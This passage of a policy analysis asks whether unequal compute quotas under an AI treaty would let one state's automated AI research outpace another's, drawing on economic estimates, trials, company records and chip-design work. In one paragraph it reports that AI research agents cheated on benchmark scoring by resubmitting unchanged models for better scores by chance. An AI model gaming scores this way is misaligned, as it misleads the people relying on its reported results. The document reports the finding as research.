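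Even mild scarcity shrinks the gap. With λ and β both at 0.5 and everything else as in the first table, the five-year ratio is 1.31 if research needs no experiments. If experiments and labour have equal weight, the ratio is 1.12 at ρ = 0, where there is no ceiling, and 1.10 at ρ = −0.4, where there is one. Over five years, most of the reduction comes from research needing experiments at all, and the ceiling adds little. The ceiling matters more later, as the ratio approaches 1.21 without it and 1.10 with it.

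### Four laboratories and two opposite answers

Evidence from washing-machine factories is a poor guide to AI research, so Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research itself in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They first show that if σ is below 1 and only AI labour can grow, algorithmic progress can explode only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. In that case, human researchers could have set off the explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

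The data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimate of σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. When compute becomes cheaper relative to staff, a firm that can easily replace one with the other should buy much more compute per employee, while a firm that needs both in fixed proportions should hardly change its mix.

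In the first version, the input is research compute, and the estimate of σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so compute and labour look like strong substitutes. In the second, the input is the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest models, and the estimate is −0.10 (standard error 0.18). In the model, σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

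Both versions describe the same spending. Between 2014 and 2024, the price of a unit of computation fell steeply relative to wages, but labs bought so much of it that wages shrank as a share of their costs. Buyers who spend a larger share of their budgets on an input as it gets cheaper are treating computation and labour as substitutes. But frontier models grew faster than computation got cheaper, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Measured by the price of experiments, labs were spending a larger share of their budgets on the input that was getting more expensive, which is what buyers do when they cannot easily replace it with labour.

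The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they estimated it as a third of each firm's training compute in every year. The news site The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. Using a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result. This method also puts the same series on both sides of the second regression, which makes the very close fit (an R² of 0.98) less reassuring.

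The ratio is doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs, which suggests that experiments took a much larger share than the ratio implies. The two sources may define training differently, however. A constant error in the ratio would not bias either estimate, but a drift in the ratio over the decade would bias both.

The first estimate, 2.58, is also less certain than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, it fell to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. When they changed how they calculated the price of compute, it fell to 0.89. A value below 1 would make researchers and compute complements, but this estimate is too close to 1 to distinguish from it. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, which seems generous for the price check. The second estimate stayed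 near or below zero in every check. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

If σ is well above 1, AI labour can substitute for experiments, and the gap between the states depends on r, as in the first table. If σ is near zero, the gap depends on how many near-frontier experiments each state can run, and a larger quota does not automatically allow more of them. For example, if the 110-unit state trains models 10% larger than its rival's, each near-frontier experiment uses 10% more compute. The state can then run exactly as many experiments as its rival, so its research is no faster.

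The state with the larger compute quota would gain research speed only by keeping its models as small as its rival's. A treaty that gave the two states unequal quotas but the same limit on the size of a training run would push it towards doing that. The state with the smaller quota might therefore prefer to let its rival train slightly larger models.

### Whether the limit would bind late

Davidson accepts that compute may eventually limit automated research, but thinks it would probably do so only after much progress. His best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0.

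Davidson argues in part that the economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by perhaps a factor of two, whereas an automated laboratory might multiply its labour by thousands. Studies over longer periods also find values closer to 0, possibly because firms reorganise production around whichever input has become plentiful. Reorganising takes a factory years, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers might do so in days or weeks.

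The economic estimates also cover the effect of adding workers but not of improving them. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every employee of a laboratory were as good as its best. The median guess was six times. If that is right, the ceiling of 5.7 must be too low, because such a laboratory would exceed it with only human staff. However, these are eight people's guesses about a hypothetical, and Davidson's view that a ceiling below 10 is implausible also rests on judgement and on conversations with researchers. He admits that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed.

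A stronger argument is that research depends on the number of experiments rather than the amount of compute, and better algorithms let the same compute run more experiments. Suppose a doubling of efficiency lets a state run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Both inputs to F then double, so F doubles whatever ρ is. This removes the ceiling, and progress accelerates by itself whenever r is above 1, as in the model without experiments.

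This works only if experiments on small models remain informative. If researchers need tests close to the size of the best current model, better algorithms don't help, because laboratories use the savings to build a larger frontier model and the tests have to grow too. Davidson replies that researchers might learn to extrapolate from ever smaller tests. He adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen significantly over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

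That last point is less decisive than it appears. A laboratory that raises its spending on a model from $1 million to $100 million can spend another $100 million on tests a thousandth of the model's size, and still run a thousand of them. Whitfill and Wu had to make an assumption about whether firms kept up their experiments in this way. A cap would also change the problem, because near-frontier tests would stop needing more compute once frontier models could no longer grow in compute. Researchers would need experiments, rather than spending records, to find out whether important discoveries require large-scale compute.

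Davidson's claim that the bottleneck comes late also depends on what counts as late. He says that varying ρ between −0.2 and 0 makes no big difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But with a thousand times today's labour, progress is already three times as fast at ρ = 0 as at −0.2. Bottlenecks also remain quite possible under his overall estimate, which gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) 100,000-fold in under a year. He calls these numbers very tentative.

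For a five-year cap, when compute starts to limit research matters more than how high the ceiling is. If efficiency triples every year, it rises 243-fold over the five years, so a bottleneck that takes effect only after a thousandfold improvement would not protect the weaker state before the agreement expired. If near-frontier experiments already hold research back, the bottleneck protects that state from the first day.

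### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much an improvement in AI models raises research effort, and whether the extra research is enough to produce an even larger improvement next time. This approach doesn't require them to choose a production function. They measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

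Their test multiplies three numbers, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds 1. One is the returns to research. They set this number to 1 because algorithmic efficiency, laboratory staff and the stock of chips have each roughly tripled every year. Another is the response of model scores to algorithmic efficiency. Across existing models, tripling training compute goes with about seven more points on the index, so this number is 6.5 if better algorithms help as much as more compute.

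Nobody has measured the middle number, which is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the index. It must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the product to exceed 1. Anthropic would be at that threshold if its research productivity rose by 15% when its staff moved from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how far below the threshold the laboratories might be, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies had not then clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive, in a survey the company published with another model, Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, whereas reaching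 the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

The average of 9% per point is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. A gain on engineering tasks also overstates the gain in research, because research needs compute as well. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that would be a gain of only 2–4% per point.

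The 15% threshold is just as uncertain, and could be too high or too low. One estimate, which counts every stage of building a model, is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. With the other numbers unchanged, this would raise the returns to research to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% from Anthropic's survey. Another study found that the initial training of small models became only 1.5 times as efficient each year, which would raise the threshold to about 42%. The slower rate may be more accurate if treaties keep training runs small, unless researchers respond by looking for methods that suit small runs.

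The calculation omits a second loop. Research that reduces the compute needed to run models gives a laboratory more AI labour from the same chips. In a fuller version of the model, this could push progress over the threshold even if the main loop alone would not.

In the equations for two capped rivals, feedback at 9% a point makes research effort rise by about 0.56% for each 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency. If r is 1, λ is 0.5, and research effort is proportional to the quota, a 10% edge leads to a ratio of 1.13 after five years and 1.24 in the long run, ignoring the benefit of training slightly larger models. With feedback at the 15% threshold, the ratio reaches 1.31 after five years and has no long-run limit, the same result as for r = 1 with AI doing all the research.

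Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback loop is getting stronger. They argue that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. The trend in surveys is also upward, though the individual figures are hard to interpret.

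If they are right, an average over 16 points understates the current strength of the loop. If the gain per point rose in a straight line from zero in February 2025, an average of 9% would mean about 17% by the time of Opus 4.8, slightly above the threshold. With a twofold gain in productivity instead of a fourfold one, the latest figure would be about 9%. The straight line is only an illustration, but negotiators who relied on the average could sign a cap believing that feedback was too weak to sustain itself when it was already strong enough.

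## Experiments on AI-assisted research and on research with little compute

The figure of 9% per point came from asking engineers how much AI helped them, and people are bad at judging this. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at METR in which 16 programmers did 246 tasks on mature open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had predicted that it would reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had reduced it by 20%.

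That result is now out of date, because the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. In August 2025 METR started a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits needed 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include zero.

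METR distrusts these numbers. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. The true time saving is therefore probably larger. But the favourable end of the first interval, 38% less time, means working only 1.6 times as fast, well short of the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported for a later model.

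A survey avoids the problem of refusals, but it again relies on people's estimates of their own gains, which can be wrong. The range of 1.4 to 2 in the previous section comes from 349 technical workers whom METR (2026) asked how much more valuable AI made their work. When METR asked about speed instead, the median answer was 3. Part of the difference comes from work that people do only because AI has made it easy, such as building a dashboard the project hardly needs. Value is the better measure for a feedback loop, since a researcher who produces unimportant things three times as fast does not speed up research threefold. The respondents also recalled a gain of 1.3 for March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown among other programmers. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

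### Research with a score to improve

Neither trial studied AI research itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that comes closer. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model, and the new model has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

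The multiple of 52 is a poor guide to real training. As Anthropic explains, it depends heavily on how wasteful the starting code is, and laboratories do not leave that much waste in their own systems for long. Comparing models on the same code is more informative and shows a very large improvement within a year, although someone had already chosen the goal and the measure of success.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents more of the research process. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip, received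 scores on several safety benchmarks, and tried again. It could not copy a stronger model's answers or use the benchmark data, and a method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

On all ten problems, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further tests also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average.

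The comparison was uneven because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat it as a direct comparison. They also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. More importantly for a compute cap, training a model to behave better does not make it more efficient. The experiment is good evidence that agents can carry out a research loop, but it doesn't measure how much that loop would raise algorithmic efficiency.

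It also gives some idea of how much a larger quota would help in this kind of research. With 10% more compute, the agents could have tried 165 methods instead of 150. If the methods' scores followed a bell curve and the attempts were independent, the best of 165 would beat the best of 150 by about 0.03 standard deviations. The attempts were not independent, because the agents built on each other's results, and this seems to have mattered more than 15 extra attempts would. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum in a test on flattery, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 23.3%. They ran each condition only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

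### Research without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research without a fixed target. The research questions came from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how far developers can control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that a model for tabular data is facing a new kind of data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for AI model use, further credit for chips, and access to the web. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

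They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. But the agents had managed the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the only technical fault a human had to fix was a bug in the software that ran the agents. This surprised the study's collaborators. Of the eleven who had been asked about it beforehand and answered, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

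The agents were much worse at deciding what to do. They started with sensible hypotheses, close to those of the original authors, but dropped them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents consulted AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions, in different software, produced similar failures.

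Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better. But both agents stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a 10% larger budget would not have helped them.

Since Chen's agents ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, the contrast probably comes more from the task than from the model. Agents do well when they can easily score each attempt. Much research on algorithmic efficiency allows this, because researchers can measure how much compute a method needs to reach a given result. Kirgis and colleagues list an automated search that beat the human baseline at quickly training a model of GPT-2's size. They do not know how much of frontier AI development consists of such work and how much requires open-ended research.

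AI models' research judgement may also be improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models for a better next step. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, judged Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

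Scores that take little compute to produce can also mislead, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. In another Anthropic experiment, agents tried to train a strong model using only the supervision of a weaker one. They recovered 97% of the performance lost through the weak supervision, while two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. But the result didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. If that happens often, a cap would slow automated research.

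### The compute behind past innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute discoveries need. It catalogues 36 improvements to the initial training of language models that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used. For each, Barnett added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and, where reported, the speed of the chips. The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips that were modest by 2025 standards. Nine improvements needed almost no operations, typically because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently, although some required hundreds or thousands of chips to test.

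Barnett then found that about half of the 36 would have fitted under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, or under a cap of eight H100 chips. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The next table shows how many improvements in his catalogue fit under five limits on operations per improvement, and how few more fit when the limit is 10% higher.

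| Limit per innovation (FLOP) | Innovations within the limit | With a 10% higher limit | With twice the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 14 | 14 | 15 |
| 10²¹ | 18 | 18 | 21 |
| 10²² | 24 | 25 | 25 |
| 10²³ | 29 | 31 | 35 |
| 10²⁴ | 36 | 36 | 36 |

Each of the 36 papers fits under 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose for a single training run. A national quota would be even less restrictive. Together, the papers' experiments total about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which a thousand H100s at full speed would complete in 17 days.

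That total leaves out a lot. The papers mostly report experiments that worked, and laboratories may have spent far more on ideas that failed and on checking the successful ones at full scale. The catalogue also omits secret methods at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and everything after initial training. But the researchers had little reason to economise, and Barnett expects that under a cap they would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier.

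The compute required is also rising, by about 2.5-fold a year among improvements that needed a significant number of operations. If this continues, the median requirement will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and Barnett thinks that caps at that level might slow progress. At this growth rate, requirements rise by 10% in about five weeks, so a state whose researchers could run experiments 10% larger than its rival's would stay above the typical requirement for only about five weeks longer.

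### Gains that depend on scale

Barnett counts every innovation equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much compute each one saves and whether the saving depends on the size of the training run. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and found that most saved less than half the compute. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer, made small models only 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes they did not test still left the total below 100, whereas an earlier statistical estimate was that training had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

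They then trained models of increasing size, comparing the transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which many language models used before the transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. When they extended this trend to the large training runs of 2023, the factor reached 352 for transformers that used an early rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. A better rule, known as Chinchilla scaling, added a factor of 3.7 at that scale, and the remaining improvements added a factor of 2.6. The three factors multiply to about 3,360.

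When this gain is measured in logarithms, so that each doubling counts equally, 88% of it depends on scale. The transformer alone accounts for 72% of the gain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) credited the transformer with about 20% of the gains over nine years, but noted that this figure could be too low if the transformer made it easier to use more compute.

The factor of 352 is extrapolated a long way from experiments whose largest models had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and it is sensitive to small errors in the measured trend. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the difference. Gundlach and colleagues do not explain the factor of 6.5 between their total and the earlier estimate, and their study stops in 2023, before reasoning models, which use more compute for each answer.

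Even so, their conclusion seems to contradict Barnett's. If most efficiency gains appear only as training runs get larger, a limit on compute may slow algorithmic progress substantially.

The transformer took very little compute to discover, but the largest benefits went to developers who later trained much larger models. A cap might allow such a discovery but prevent most of the gain from it. Chinchilla scaling would be harder to discover under a cap, because the original discovery took about 10²³ FLOP. On small models, it gives similar results to the rule it replaced, and researchers had got the old rule wrong partly because their experiments were small. Under a tight cap, they might have kept using the old rule.

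### What a 10% larger quota would change

On Barnett's evidence, the state with 100 units could discover nearly everything that the state with 110 could, but it would make fewer attempts. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest a small additional advantage for the larger state if it uses its quota to train larger models. The total gain from the set of improvements they consider is about 20-fold for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP and 3,360-fold for one of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. If the gain rises smoothly between those sizes, a run that is 10% larger benefits about 3.5% more from the same improvements. That difference would not grow during the cap unless the ratio between the two states' training runs also grew.

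Slower progress on both sides would have a larger effect. Apart from the switch to the transformer, the improvements in their reconstruction together raise efficiency about 9.5-fold at the scale of 2023. If all of that gain came in the six years after the transformer appeared, efficiency at a fixed scale rose about 1.5-fold a year, compared with the threefold annual rise assumed in the growth models. If r is 1 and λ is 0.5, starting from the slower rate cuts the leader's advantage after five years from 31% to 10%. If the unexplained factor of 6.5 also belongs to those six years, the rate is about twofold a year and the advantage is 18%. The lag between the two states is 2.8 months in every case.

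That calculation assumes that nobody finds another invention as important as the transformer. If one state found such an invention and kept it secret, an efficiency gain of even ten or twenty times would make a 10% difference in quotas almost irrelevant. If each state's chance of making the discovery is proportional to its research compute, the state with 110 units would make it first about 52% of the time. The smaller state has reason to worry about such an invention, but equal quotas would reduce its risk of being second only from 52% to 50%.

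### Giving research teams different budgets

All this evidence is indirect, since Barnett looked at how much compute researchers used when it was plentiful, and Gundlach and colleagues tested inventions that already existed. In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill proposed a more direct test, which would randomly assign different compute budgets to researchers and compare how much each group improved its algorithms. If the groups with little compute did nearly as well, experiments would not be much of a bottleneck. Ho and Whitfill also suggested experiments to find out how much progress comes from better training data, and how reliably methods from small training runs work in large ones.

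No one appears to have published a trial that randomly assigns compute budgets. METR's trials randomised access to AI, but not compute, and Chen and colleagues gave every method the same half hour on one chip. Gundlach and colleagues have partly done the test of small and large runs, but only with tiny models and without experiments on training data. Ho and Whitfill warn that a test at the frontier needs enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have. Some of the missing evidence may have to come from company records. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running models.

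Agents could make the budget trial much cheaper. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for each agent's use of Claude, compared with $150 for a human researcher, so someone could repeat their setup many times with different amounts of chip time. The trial would have to compare budgets that differ by a factor of two or ten and estimate the effect of a 10% edge from the result, because that effect would be too small to measure directly. With λ at 0.5, 10% more compute speeds up research by only about 5%. METR's second trial had more than 800 tasks, and its narrower confidence interval was still 24 percentage points wide.

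## Company records on AI research and chip design

Trials and experiments measure AI on assigned tasks. Outsiders depend mainly on AI companies for evidence of its effect on real research, and those companies choose what to measure, how to define it and how much to publish. Their headline figures in 2026 included 80%, 26% and eightfold, each of which measures something different.

### Code and the work around it

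Claude wrote 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its production systems in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and the other 20% includes code that other software generated automatically. Its leaders have also quoted 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code.

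In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. This comes closer to showing how much faster the company works than the share of code written by AI does. But Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

The size of the overstatement depends on the rest of the job. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who notes that colleagues disagree with his assumptions, starts from the case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. Suppose a researcher used to spend half the week coding and half on other work, and each project needs the two in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instantaneous, the researcher could finish only twice as many projects, and so would produce only twice as much useful code. An eightfold rise in code doesn't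 fit this example, so either other work took up less than an eighth of the week, researchers now use code in place of other work, or much of the extra code is worth less than the old code was.

If coding becomes eight times as fast, the researcher's output rises roughly 1.8- to 2.8-fold. The lower figure applies if code and other work are needed in fixed proportions. The higher figure applies if code can partly replace other work (a Cobb–Douglas function with equal weights), in which case the amount of code rises eightfold, as Anthropic observed.

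Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, and Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned anyone to them for that long. Human code review has become a bottleneck at the company, and staff have far more ideas and prototypes than they can pursue.

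### Shares and milestones

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from the R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic introduced in September 2026. The index uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without a human. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic says AI "leads" at AL4, where it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

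The index has an advantage over test scores because Anthropic examined Slack messages and other records of actual work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that the existing data on automated AI research consist mostly of capability benchmarks, which may not reflect what happens in practice. But companies have no standard method for examining work records, and Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI output, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

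The index also measures automation rather than speed. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because supervision takes time. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. A 10% larger compute quota could support about 3,000 more agents, but it would not provide more people to check their work.

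In a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI claimed that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that handles well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and choose the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had still needed human intervention. OpenAI's next target is an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. There is no way to convert the intern milestone into a share of work or a rate of progress, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's index.

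### The pace of progress

How fast the models improve is what matters for a compute cap, and in September 2026 the evidence on this was mixed. Anthropic's system card (technical report) for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained twofold acceleration. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

A newer assessment by METR partly supersedes the first of these. From August to October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the estimate is 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

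The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the Opus 5.5 card had already put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. A later card, for Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, so a rival government that watched only public releases could easily miss an acceleration. The three numbers alone don't show that progress sped up further in those weeks.

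METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's current acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. Taken literally, it means that Anthropic would be moving at 1.18 times its old pace without AI, and that AI makes it about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats those answers as very weak evidence, partly because people gave them with little thought and partly because one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

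METR's estimate also has weaknesses. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, where agents are strongest. That may be why it rose while Naam saw no movement in OpenAI's research tasks. Progress in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow. Readers cannot verify most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that publication might give others "a roadmap", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If they are right, a follower could learn a good deal from how the leader uses AI, as well as from its algorithms.

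If compute and algorithms contributed equally to the index before October 2025, and training compute has kept growing as before, then a 1.9-fold overall pace means that algorithms are improving at 2.8 times their former rate. A cap would stop the growth in compute but not the improvement in algorithms. Suppose r is 1, λ is 0.5, and the state with 110 units keeps its 10% edge over the state with 100 for five years. At the faster rate, the leader's algorithms would become 2.1 times as efficient as the follower's, compared with 1.31 times in the earlier calculation.

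That result probably overstates the danger. It assumes that one company's best year would repeat for five years, and Anthropic was adding compute for both experiments and training throughout. METR foresaw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times and has little confidence in this conclusion. It also did not study a company under a cap. A faster pace does not prove that the acceleration would sustain itself with compute held fixed, the condition that Cunningham and colleagues tested with older survey data.

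### What AI has done for chip design

Chip designers first decide what processing units and memory a chip should have. They describe the circuits in a specialised programming language, software turns that description into logic gates, and engineers then arrange the parts on the silicon and connect them with wires. They test for errors repeatedly between these steps, because a mistake in a finished chip causes months of delay. AI has contributed to several steps, mostly in narrow ways.

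Google's AlphaChip arranges large blocks, such as memory units, on a chip. It places them one at a time on a grid and learns by trial and error from a score that penalises long wires and crowding. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) reported in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* that the system took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers. Google has used it on several generations of its own AI chips, the TPUs. For the Trillium generation, Google reported that AlphaChip placed 25 blocks and shortened the wires by 6.2% compared with human layouts. Shorter wires reduce power use and signal delay, but shortening them by 6.2% does not make a chip 6.2% faster.

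Other engineers dispute that AlphaChip is better than existing tools. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) rebuilt parts of the system for *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* and found that commercial software and simulated annealing, a much older search method, often did better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the critics had not first trained the system on other chips, as the original method required, and had used far less computing power. Google's use of the layouts in real products is good evidence that they work, but weaker evidence that no conventional tool could have produced them. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on Google's designs, which are confidential.

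Nvidia used a similar learning method, PrefixRL, to design small arithmetic circuits. One adder was as fast as the version from a leading commercial tool and 25% smaller. Nvidia put nearly 13,000 copies of AI-designed circuits into the H100, but these occupy only a small part of the chip, which has 80 billion transistors.

Google's AlphaEvolve, presented in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests them, and builds on the best ones. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming TPU. Google's engineers confirmed that the change was correct, but the standard design software later found the same saving on its own.

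AlphaEvolve's larger measured gains came from software for existing hardware. A better rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Making one important routine 23% faster cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. These are Google's own figures. If these gains are typical, a state with such tools would gain a few per cent of useful compute over a rival without them, which is less than the 10% quota advantage unless the gains accumulated over many rounds.

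### From a design to a working data centre

An improved algorithm can run on existing chips as soon as researchers finish it. A new chip commonly takes two years or more to design, and the factory then needs around three months to process each wafer, the silicon disc that chips are cut from. The chips must then be packaged, tested, assembled into servers and installed. Even then, most of the chips in use are older models. Chris McGuire's forecast of Nvidia's output in *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that each new chip makes up 20% of production in its first year and 80% in its second. An AI tool that halved the design time would not shorten the later steps.

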